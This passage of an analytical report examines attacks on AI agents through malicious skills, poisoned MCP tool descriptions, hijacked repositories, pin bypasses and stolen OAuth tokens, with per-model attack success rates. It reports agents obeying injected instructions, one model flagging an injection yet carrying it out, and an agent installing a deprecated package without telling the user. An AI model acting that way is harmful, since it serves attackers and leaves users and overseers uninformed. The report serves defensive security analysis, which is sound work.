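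OpenClaw also recruited a security adviser. It acknowledged that scanning is "not a silver bullet", particularly against harmful instructions written in plain language.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the new checks had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for a financial charting service. They used the same kind of false prerequisite as the January campaign to install data-stealing software on Macs. A third, which delivered Atomic Stealer, was still available in mid-May even though another security company had publicly reported it in March.

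The other two made money for their authors without installing malware:

- One presented itself as a financial adviser for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the author's website and always recommend them through links that earned the author a commission. The author could change the list at any time after installation.
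- The other directed agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency in the author's digital wallet. The author could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and sell once their activity had attracted outside buyers.

In both schemes the agent followed the skill's instructions, and the harm came from whose interests the agent served. A scanner would need to analyse the business arrangement to detect the problem.

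OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June ClawHub announced that Nvidia would also help to screen skills. The five cases do not show what share of skills were malicious or how many others remained. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the findings because it now sells Koi's product for controlling agent software. Even so, the two skills from May show that a well-known trick could still get through more than three months after it was first disclosed.

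### How often poisoned tools succeed

Whether a poisoned tool does harm depends heavily on which model reads it. The broadest recent test is by Shaikh and Montaruli, who ran 45 attack scenarios on each of 18 models in twelve setups in late July 2026. Of the 9,720 planned tests, 9,215 produced a usable result. In each test, the agent received an ordinary request while connected to one benign server and one malicious one, and it could access a folder containing a planted secret.

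The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the usable tests, but the results for individual models ranged from almost none to about half.

| Model | Successful attacks | Usable tests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
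| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The tests counted three outcomes as success. In 65% of the successful attacks, the agent made the call the attacker wanted, but the researchers' monitoring server received nothing. In 23% the server received a request without the secret, and in 12% it received the secret itself. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in 255 tests, or 2.8% of the total. This figure understates the danger, because many of the other calls went to dummy tools that only recorded the request, whereas a real attacker's tool would have sent the data.

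The choice of framework usually made much less difference than the choice of model. In nine of the twelve setups, attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time overall. In one of the others, the rate was only 16.6%, because that setup rejects two tools with the same name, which happened to block some of the scenarios. None of the setups had a defence designed for poisoned descriptions, so a company that switches to a cheaper model may lose most of its protection without changing anything else.

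A company also cannot assume that a model will stop when it identifies an attack. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but still carried out the instruction.

Results from 2025 models were much worse. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) describes 32 test cases, each run five times on eight models. Attacks meant to run commands on the user's computer succeeded 98% of the time with GPT-4o, 96% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 98% with a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents also completed the user's own task in at least 97% of those runs, so a victim would have seen nothing unusual.

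Another early benchmark, MCPTox, used 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), more capable models were often easier to exploit in this benchmark, possibly because they follow instructions more precisely. That pattern no longer holds everywhere. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. The researchers think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invested in safety training.

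Better models can't fix every weakness. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examines attacks that use the tools web pages offer to agents, and compares older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). For one kind of misleading tool description, the average attack success rate fell from 35% with the older models to 17% with the newer ones. For another kind, it stayed at 36%. Attacks on how web pages register their tools still succeeded at least 94% of the time on average, which suggests that the protocol itself needs to change.

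### How often poisoned skills succeed

Attacks through skills have succeeded more often than attacks through tool descriptions in several tests, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Schmotz and colleagues tested models from late 2025 on 202 combinations of harmful instructions and ordinary tasks. The models carried out plainly harmful instructions, such as deleting files or encrypting them for ransom, from 8.5% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini). When the harm depended on context, as in the backup example, the range was 41% to 79%. A warning in the agent's standing instructions generally lowered these rates but did not prevent the attacks.

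Somewhat newer models still varied in which attacks worked on them. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) reports tests of harmful skills in OpenClaw itself. Claude Opus 4.6 was vulnerable only to skills that recommended malicious software packages. GPT-5.3 Codex was also vulnerable to skills that leaked data or installed something that would keep running later. The tests used only two requests per skill with each model, so small differences between models mean little.

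Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, but a real attacker can try again. Against GPT-5.2, Schmotz and colleagues' plainly harmful instructions succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts. When the researchers tried each instruction from a smaller set at five different points in the skill file, 38.9% succeeded at least once.

Attacks that adapt to the model succeed even more often. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites research in which an attacking agent revised a skill after observing the victim's behaviour, with success rates of 34% to 57% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also cites a method that succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-5.2 on 25 of Schmotz and colleagues' tasks. Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios did not adapt, so the very low success rates against the best models in July 2026 may not hold against an attacker who has time to practise on the same model.

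## How an approved tool becomes unsafe later

The ClawHavoc skills were harmful from the day they appeared on ClawHub, so a careful review could have caught them. Other tools pass a careful review and become dangerous later. A company approves a tool based on what the tool contains, who controls it and what researchers know about its flaws at the time. Any of these can change while the tool stays on the approved list.

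A tool can become unsafe without any change to its own files. In June 2026 a security company placed a harmless-looking skill in popular marketplaces and advertised it. After the skill passed every check, the company replaced the content behind a link in it. An agent follows such a link when it runs the skill, possibly weeks after the review. A business that had installed the skill would have found its copy identical to the approved one. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the episode from the records it left on GitHub.

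AIR Security, the company behind the test, later reported in *Plugin4Shell* that it had gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) advised scepticism about this figure because AIR was its only source and was launching its own managed skill marketplace.

The same weakness is worse in remote MCP servers, because the operator can change the code and tool descriptions without the company installing anything.

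### A harmful update from the publisher

The best-documented case of a harmful update to an MCP server is postmark-mcp, from September 2025. Postmark is a service for sending emails from software, and it maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. Koi reported in the original disclosure that a software engineer copied that server's code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Plushcap's *Information Regarding Malicious "postmark-mcp" Package* summarizes a statement from Postmark that it had no part in the package.

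Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an extra address in the BCC field of every email the server sent. BCC sends a copy that the other recipients cannot see, so the developer received the company's invoices, password resets and internal memos without anyone noticing.

The agent had no chance to notice either, because the server's code added the extra address after the agent had written the email and called the tool. The server then correctly reported that it had sent the message. A model that resisted every poisoned description in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests would still have sent these emails, because the attack contained no text for the model to read.

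The harmful version became publicly known within about nine days of its release. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives the release date as 17 September, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the package as malicious on 26 September. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation. This stopped new installations, but existing copies kept forwarding email until someone removed them.

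The developer uploaded the package on 15 September, according to The Hacker News (2025). If that was the first upload, all fifteen harmless versions came out in about two days, which left little time for anyone to start depending on them. That would make Koi's claim that these versions built up trust less convincing.

Koi's estimate of the damage starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% of them were in active use, each at a different organisation:

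1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi calls this estimate a guess. The figure of 1,500 is plausible, since The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in the short time the package was available. The other numbers are not based on data, and some of the 1,643 downloads were probably of the harmless versions. The true number of organisations could be far below 300, and Koi does not identify any in its disclosure.

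Attackers have since used delayed updates on a larger scale. Zenity Labs, a security research team, found a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads of one family of these skills. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but users had to delete their installed copies by hand.

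A marketplace that scans its tools can still miss such an update. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* summarises research by the security company Orca on one skill marketplace. The marketplace scanned a skill when it first appeared and again when its popularity passed certain thresholds, so a publisher could make a harmful change between scans. Users could update all their skills at once, without reviewing each change or staying on an approved version. A new skill could also override an installed one of the same name without an alert. Orca's researchers combined these weaknesses in three working demonstrations, each of which ran their code on the user's machine. The researchers could also inflate a skill's install count without logging in.

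### Takeover of an abandoned project

A publisher can stay honest and still lose control of a tool's address. A GitHub repository's address includes the name of the account that owns it. When the owner renames the account, GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, so old links keep working and there is little reason to update them. But the old account name becomes available, and an attacker can register it and create a repository with the same name as the original. The old links then lead to the attacker's code.

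GitHub calls this repo-jacking. According to GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024), people who fetch code straight from GitHub are directly exposed to it, but those who get software only through a package manager such as npm are not. Users of agent skills are mostly exposed. In the marketplace that Orca Security studied, the website displayed a skill's description and audit results, but installation usually fetched the files from GitHub. The listing can therefore look unchanged after the code has a new owner.

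In March 2026 the security feed CraftedSignal (2026) reported 121 skills that depended on seven vulnerable repositories. Because one repository can hold many skills, an attacker could compromise all 121 by taking over those seven repositories.

AIR Security reports a much larger figure. In its SkillJacking research, 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the repositories behind them, "affecting 134,000 agents". AIR presents this as a demonstration of what an attacker could do, and *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026), a German-language account of AIR's work, also describes the access as AIR's own. The 134,000 agents are therefore not known to be victims of a criminal campaign.

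AIR repeats the total in *Plugin4Shell* without explaining how it counted an agent. If it added up marketplace installations, the total includes people who tried a skill once and never used it again. Requests to a hijacked repository would be better evidence that computers still fetch code from it, although one computer can make many requests. Only code that ran inside an agent and reported back would show that an outsider could control that agent. Without the method, the figure supports the claim that many skills in use depended on addresses an outsider could take over, but it does not show that 134,000 agents would have run an attacker's instructions.

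AIR also has a commercial interest in a high number. It sells a vetted marketplace, Air Marketplace, and a product, Air Filter, and says in *Plugin4Shell* that companies using them were not affected by that flaw.

Web addresses inside a skill can also come under the control of malicious parties. Skill authors often use invented domains as placeholders in their examples. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found some of these domains redirecting visitors to scams. The domains appear in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The researchers observed the redirects on Macs, and the sites hide them from some visitors, so a reviewer who opens the link may see nothing wrong. A placeholder domain does harm only if an agent or user visits it, so the 349 skills contain a risky link but have not necessarily led to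 attacks.

### Why version pinning works

Version pinning fixes an installation to one exact reviewed version, so later changes do not reach the user. GitHub recommends it as a defense against repo-jacking. It would also have protected anyone who pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 from the line added later.

Pinning is strongest when it relies on the code itself instead of a label. Git, which most software projects use to record changes, saves each state of a project as a commit. It identifies each commit by a hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from the project's content and history. If a publisher changes one character of the code, the new commit has a different hash.

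A marketplace can review a plug-in, record the hash of the reviewed commit and have every agent install that commit. If the publisher later adds something harmful, agents won't install it unless the marketplace approves a commit that contains it. If a stranger takes over the repository and fills it with other code, the approved commit will no longer be there and the installation should fail.

The protection covers only what is in the commit. It would not have stopped AIR's June test, in which the changed content was on a website. Code on a remote server can also still change, and so can packages if a skill's instructions have the agent install the newest versions. The protection also works only if the installing program checks that it received the code it requested.

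### How Plugin4Shell got around the pin

Four widely used coding agents did not make that check: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR Security found the flaw in May 2026, told the developers in June and published it on 17 September under the name Plugin4Shell.

All four fetched plug-ins with Git and requested the approved commit. Git accepts names as well as hashes in such a request, and a repository's owner chooses many of those names. An attacker who controlled a plug-in's repository could use a misleading name to make Git fetch different code. The agent then installed the attacker's code and reported that the approved version had installed normally.

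To fix this, the agent checks the hash of the commit it actually received after fetching the code, and stops if it differs from the approved one. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, estimates that this takes one line of code.

Automatic updates made the flaw more serious because the victim no longer had to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins by default, according to Sakis. In the attack AIR describes, a publisher first submits a harmless plug-in, which passes review. The publisher later makes a harmless update, and the marketplace approves its hash. After that approval, the publisher sets up the misleading name, and agents that already have the plug-in fetch the malicious code at their next automatic update.

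The four developers responded very differently. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the developers' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Developer's response | Status on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the installed commit, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
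| GitHub Copilot | GitHub pointed out that its code-hosting platform blocks the names the attack needs | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not repair it | No fix planned |

GitHub's answer is correct for plug-ins stored on GitHub, which are safe from the version of the attack that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. But Copilot also accepts plug-ins from other hosts, and Sakis notes that Bitbucket and privately run Git servers do not offer the same protection. Gemini CLI had a slightly different fault, which GitHub's rule does not block.

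AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" describes how many people use the four products. Fewer were in real danger, because an attacker also needed control of the repository behind a plug-in that the victim had installed. For three of the agents, that repository also had to be somewhere other than GitHub. Sakis, citing The Register, reported no known attacks as of 21 September.

Companies may still have had trouble learning that they needed to update. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 cover scrolling, dropped connections and loading speed, but not the fix. OpenAI's change log has a short entry for its fix. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier that many companies use to track which flaws they have fixed, and none of the four developers had issued a security notice. A company that had frozen Claude Code at an older version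 to avoid unreviewed changes would have kept the flaw.

### Retired tools that agents still install

Freezing any software at one version blocks fixes as well as attacks that arrive through updates. Some tools will never receive another fix, so updating them to the newest version doesn't help.

MCPhantom, a study by Glow Labs, the research team at the security company Glow, shows how such tools still reach developers' computers. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes the study, which reviewed transcripts of real sessions with AI coding tools. In one example, a developer asked the agent to "set up a GitHub MCP". GitHub maintains its own server, but the agent chose an old one that Anthropic had published as a reference example. That server's maintainers had archived its repository in May 2025, with a notice that it would receive no more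 security updates.

In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the old package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user asked for the package by name. A model learns package names from text written before its training ended, and the reference servers were prominent in the protocol's early months. The pattern appeared in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Claude Cowork and Claude's chat product, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

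Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a retired server. The 98% figure describes where the server's name came from in those sessions. It doesn't measure how often agents choose a retired server when a current one is available.

The retired packages have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, roughly a million a month, and five of them are among npm's 100 most downloaded MCP packages. These figures are good evidence that the packages are still widely used, but weaker evidence about which packages agents choose, because old configuration files and tutorials also cause downloads.

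Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent start any program on the computer instead of the browser. The host application treats this call as covered by the developer's earlier approval of web browsing. Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit the flaws as of November 2026.

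The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope because the server was no longer maintained. They offered to look into marking the npm package as deprecated, which would warn users but not prevent installation.

A company's usual security tools are unlikely to raise an alarm. Developers often start these servers with npx, a command that fetches and runs an npm package, so the server does not appear in the dependency files that security software checks for outdated components. The flaws also have no CVE numbers for scanners to match. To monitoring software on the computer, the installation looks like a developer downloading any other public package.

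Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, sees drawbacks in most of the possible fixes. The makers of host applications could block retired servers or warn users, but any that did nothing would leave their users exposed. Model developers could update their models' information about packages, but Cohen thinks this is too expensive to be likely. Cohen thinks only fixes by the packages' owners would protect people who keep using the old servers, and those owners have declined to make them.

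Telling the agent to check a package before installing it may not be enough. In one session the agent looked up the package on npm and received the message "This package is deprecated." It installed the package anyway and did not tell the user.

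## How credentials and tool combinations spread the damage

A third-party tool can put a company at risk even when its code is harmless, its author is honest and its version is up to date. Many tools hold credentials for the company's other systems, so an attacker who breaks into a tool's supplier can use them to reach the company's email or customer records. Agents also use several tools at once, and the combination can be dangerous even if each tool is safe on its own.

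### How an OAuth grant works

An employee who connects an AI tool to a work mailbox usually gives it an OAuth token instead of the mailbox password. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, describe the exchange, which for a mailbox works like this:

1. The tool asks the employee for access to the mailbox.
2. The employee logs in to the email service and approves the request. The tool receives an authorization grant, which represents that approval.
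3. The tool presents the grant to an authorization server and receives an access token in return. The token carries the scope and duration that the employee approved.
4. The tool sends the token with every later request. The email service checks that the token is valid and returns the data.

The employee's password and any second check, such as a code from a phone, matter only in step 2. Access then depends on bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A thief who has one can start at step 4, and the requests look like ordinary ones from an approved tool. Changing the password may not help. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by a security company, notes that these tokens keep working after a password change and that companies rarely review them after the first approval.

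A token's scope limits what a thief can do with it, so someone who steals a token for reading a calendar cannot use it to send email. But a scope does not restrict an action to the purpose the employee had in mind. A tool allowed to read a mailbox in order to summarise it can also read the password reset emails in it. Each service defines its own scopes, and no central list of them exists, so an employee who understands one service's permissions may misjudge another's.

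An access token's expiry time often limits a thief less than it seems to. In the standard's sample response, the access token expires after an hour but comes with a refresh token, which the tool can exchange for a new access token without asking the employee again. This is useful for an agent that works overnight, but a thief who takes both tokens may keep access for much longer than an hour.

A calendar app needs access only to a calendar, but an agent decides what to do as it works, so its developer has a reason to ask up front for every permission the agent might need.

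### From an AI office tool to Vercel's customers

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and other software for developers and runs the skills.sh catalogue, disclosed a break-in that had begun at another company, Context.ai. In June 2025 Context.ai had released an AI office suite whose agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in other applications.

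At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so no purchase would have prompted a security review. Vercel's Google Workspace settings also appear to have let the employee grant this access without anyone else's approval.

Trend Micro reports that malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole credentials in about February 2026. By March the attacker was inside the servers that Context.ai rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), where the company kept its users' OAuth tokens. Context.ai detected the intrusion, hired a forensic firm and shut the servers down. In April, it learned from information Vercel provided that the attacker had probably copied tokens. Shutting down the servers could not stop the attacker from using these tokens, because they gave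 access to Google accounts and worked without Context.ai's servers.

According to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker moved into Vercel's internal systems, listed customers' environment variables and decrypted those not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to paid services.

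Vercel classed a variable as "non-sensitive" unless the customer had marked it as sensitive, so non-sensitive variables could include database passwords. Vercel advised customers to replace every credential stored in an unmarked variable. Deleting the project was not enough, because a stolen database password would still work.

The damage could therefore reach companies that had never heard of Context.ai. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials there. These figures don't measure how many credentials the attacker took. One customer said that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, that a key they had stored only in Vercel had leaked. If that report is right, at least one credential was circulating before Vercel told its customers to replace theirs.

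### What the attacker did not reach

Vercel first identified what it called a limited subset of affected customers, and later found a small number of additional accounts. It also found a few customer accounts with signs of a separate compromise that did not appear to have started at Vercel.

Vercel confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket that the attacker had not tampered with the npm packages Vercel publishes. This was the most important limit on the damage, because a harmful package would have spread to developers who had no Vercel account. The bulletin lists only non-sensitive variables as decrypted, and Trend Micro concluded that the attacker did not appear to have accessed the sensitive ones. Context.ai says its product for businesses, which runs on customers' own systems, was not affected either.

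Someone on a criminal forum claimed to have Vercel's source code and about 580 employee records. Trend Micro treats those claims as unverified. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

Neither company describes an attack on an AI model. Arcade, which works on agent security, says the cause was not prompt injection, a bug in a language model or a flaw in MCP. The attacker could have done the same with a token from a travel-booking app if an employee had given that app the same permissions. Context.ai's product mattered because its agents needed access to other applications, so the company stored tokens that were valuable to an attacker.

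### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Eight months earlier, a similar theft had affected far more companies. Businesses use Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to talk to website visitors. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support tickets.

The attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to the investigation summary in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attacker used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more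 than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attacker then searched the exported data for more credentials. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reported that the attacker logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how it organised its support tickets. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of the tickets in just over three minutes. Customers sometimes paste keys into a ticket when they ask for help, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that let software use its services) in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and found no sign that anyone had misused them. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the theft.

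As in the Vercel case, the attacker stole tokens from a supplier and used them as they were designed to work. Larsen and colleagues state that there was no flaw in Salesforce's core platform and no compromise of Google Workspace itself. The main difference is that one employee's token gave access to Vercel, which held other companies' secrets, whereas Drift's stored tokens gave direct access to hundreds of companies' accounts.

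Drift customers without the Salesforce connection were also at risk, though Salesloft had first indicated that they were unaffected. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. They then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. The email tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so the attacker could not use them to read colleagues' mail.

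OAuth tokens were also easier to cancel than API keys. Salesloft could invalidate the affected tokens centrally by replacing its client keys, which Drift used to identify itself to other services. Customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to find and revoke that key themselves.

### Tools that are harmless apart

In both thefts, the attacker first had to steal a token. An agent with the wrong combination of tools can make that step unnecessary, because it already has access and can take instructions from text an outsider wrote. To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read outside text, reach private information and send data out. Simon Willison, the developer quoted earlier, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

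Suppose a company gives its support agent three tools. One reads incoming tickets, another looks up customer accounts, and the third sends messages to outside delivery firms. All three are well written and have an obvious purpose, so a reviewer who examined them one at a time would probably approve them all. An attacker then opens a ticket that contains a prompt injection. The agent reads the ticket, looks up other customers' details and sends them to an address the attacker chose.

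Removing any one tool would stop this particular theft. Without the ticket reader, the attacker cannot give the agent instructions. Without the account lookup, the agent can reach little worth stealing, and without the message tool, the data stays inside the company.

Some tools cover more than one of these roles. A mailbox tool that can read and send email covers all three, because strangers can write to the mailbox, the mailbox contains private messages, and the tool can send them to anyone. A web browsing tool can read an attacker's page and send data out, since the address of a page it requests can contain information. A company can therefore have all three roles covered with fewer tools than it expects.

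An attacker may be able to go beyond theft and take control of the computer if one of the tools can run commands. Pynt, a company that sells security software for APIs and MCP, demonstrated this on working setups. In one, a tool fetched a web page the researchers had prepared, and the agent passed its contents to another tool, which ran them as commands. In another, a crafted email led the agent to run code through a code interpreter. Neither action required anyone's approval.

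### Does risk rise from 9% to 92%?

Pynt also tried to measure how quickly these combinations arise. Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* analysed popular MCP setups from public documentation and open-source agent frameworks. It recorded whether each setup accepted input from an untrusted source, such as email or web pages, and whether it had a "sensitive capability", a broad category that runs from basic file operations to control of cloud services.

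In a July announcement, Pynt (2025) reported that 72% of the servers had a sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input, and 9% met both conditions, which it classed as high-risk. It estimated that the risk rises to 36% with two servers, 52% with three, and 92% with ten.

One way to test the last number is to ignore combinations altogether. If each server independently has a 9% chance of being high-risk, the chance that a set of ten contains at least one such server is:

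1 − 0.91^10 = 0.61, or 61%

Pynt's figure is 31 percentage points higher because it includes sets of servers in which one accepts untrusted input and another has a sensitive capability, but no single server has both traits. A company that checked its servers one at a time would find nothing high-risk in those sets.

That gap is probably too large, however. Yosef did not disclose how he calculated the estimates, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, but a simple formula reproduces all of them. A set of servers avoids the problem if none has a sensitive capability or if none accepts untrusted input. The formula subtracts the probabilities of those two cases from 1. It then adds back the sets that lack both traits, because it has subtracted them twice. For *n* servers chosen at random, the result is:

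1 − 0.19^n − 0.78^n + 0.06^n

The share of servers with no sensitive capability is 0.19, the share with no untrusted input is 0.78, and the share with neither is 0.06. These shares are correct only if Pynt's 72%, 13% and 9% are groups that don't overlap, which leaves 6% with neither trait.

Pynt's announcement describes the groups differently. It defines the 9% as servers that have both of the other traits, so they should already be part of the 72% and the 13%. In that case 28% of servers have no sensitive capability, 87% accept no untrusted input and 24% have neither trait. For ten servers, the calculation becomes:

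1 − 0.28^10 − 0.87^10 + 0.24^10 = 0.75, or 75%

| Servers | Pynt's estimate | Only single high-risk servers count | Combinations count, with Pynt's shares as worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

Either Pynt described its groups imprecisely, or it counted the 9% twice and overstated the result for ten servers by about 17 points. Even in the lower estimate, combinations add 14 points to the 61%.

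Under the lower estimate, a set of three servers has a 98% chance of including at least one with a sensitive capability. The exposure of a larger set therefore depends almost entirely on whether any of its servers accepts untrusted input, and only 13% of servers do. If an agent already has powerful tools, the first tool that accepts untrusted input deserves the closest examination.

These percentages do not measure a particular company's risk, because companies do not choose servers at random. An email tool and a code interpreter are enough to create the problem immediately, while ten tools that read internal databases may never bring in outside text.

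### Exposure and attacks

Pynt counted setups that an attacker could exploit in principle, not attacks on companies. VentureBeat, a technology news site, nevertheless reported that ten MCP plug-ins create "a 92% probability of exploitation". Pynt's own phrase, "exploitation risk", is easy to read that way.

A probability of exploitation would need a time period, such as a year, and Pynt's figure has none. The probability would also have to include the chance that an attacker targets the company, that the agent reads the attacker's text and that the model follows it. Whether the text is followed depends heavily on the model, as Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools showed, so two companies with identical tools could face very different odds.

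Pynt's definition can also miss a danger. It requires untrusted input and a sensitive capability, but has no separate test for whether the agent holds private data or can send it out. A set of tools that can edit unimportant files could therefore get the same high-risk label as one with access to far more valuable data.

### How often agents share credentials

A stolen token or a bad combination of tools does more harm when several agents share the same credentials, because each agent then has whatever access the others need. Survey estimates of how common shared credentials are vary widely.

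VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* surveyed 107 companies with more than 100 employees in June 2026. In 74 of them (69%), at least some agents shared credentials. The respondents chose to take part and were not a random sample. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* put the share at nearly two-thirds in a later survey.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, on how agents usually identify themselves when they act. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 43% of organisations used shared or generic service accounts (accounts for software rather than a person), 36% gave agents their own identity, and 31% let agents act under an employee's identity. The survey's sponsor, Aembit, sells software for managing agents' identities.

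A third survey seems to contradict both. Cequence Security and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security leaders, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 3% said their agents shared or inherited credentials, and 54.5% said they required a unique identity for each agent and enforced the rule. But another 32.2% had such a rule and enforced it inconsistently, so some of their agents may well share credentials too. VentureBeat counted a company if any of its agents shared credentials, which gives a higher number than a question about company policy.

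Convenience is one likely reason for sharing credentials. In Baron's survey, 43% of respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's authentication took one to ten days of engineering work. Reusing an existing account with the right permissions saves most of that work, but it also gives the agent every other permission the account has. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, although most of those agreed only "somewhat".

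Companies that share credentials may also have more incidents. VentureBeat found that 47 of the 74 companies that shared credentials (63.5%) had an agent security incident or near-miss in the past year, compared with 9 of the 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own identity. VentureBeat suggests that a difference of this size is significant, but the groups are small enough that chance could explain it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 46 percentage points. VentureBeat describes the relationship as an association, not proof of a cause.

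### Why sharing makes investigation harder

After an incident, investigators need to know which agent acted, what instructed it and what else it touched. A log normally records the account that made each request. If five agents share an account, the log shows that one of them exported a customer list, but not which one. If an agent uses an employee's account, investigators may not be able to tell whether the employee or the agent made a request.

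In Baron's survey, only 32% of organisations could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary describes the other 68% as organisations that "cannot clearly distinguish" them. This overstates the result, because respondents who could usually tell the difference might also have chosen a weaker answer. The survey also found that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action back to whoever or whatever started it, though only 25% agreed strongly.

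The Drift thefts show that giving a tool its own account makes an attack easier to detect, trace and stop. Drift had its own user account in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, and Salesloft could publish the internet addresses from which genuine Drift traffic came, so a successful login from anywhere else was suspect. The attacker deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare used the remaining logs to reconstruct the attack almost to the second. It could then disable the Drift account without locking out employees or other software. A company whose agents share one account must either cut them all off or leave the attacker's access in place while it works out which agent to stop.

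## How many tools are dangerous, and how reliable the counts are

Published estimates of the share of agent tools with a security problem range from zero to nearly 97%. The studies use different definitions of a security problem, and most rely on scanners that raise many false alarms. When people check the alerts by hand, the numbers usually fall, in one case by about 96%. None of the studies below measures how many companies these tools have harmed.

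### What the main studies counted

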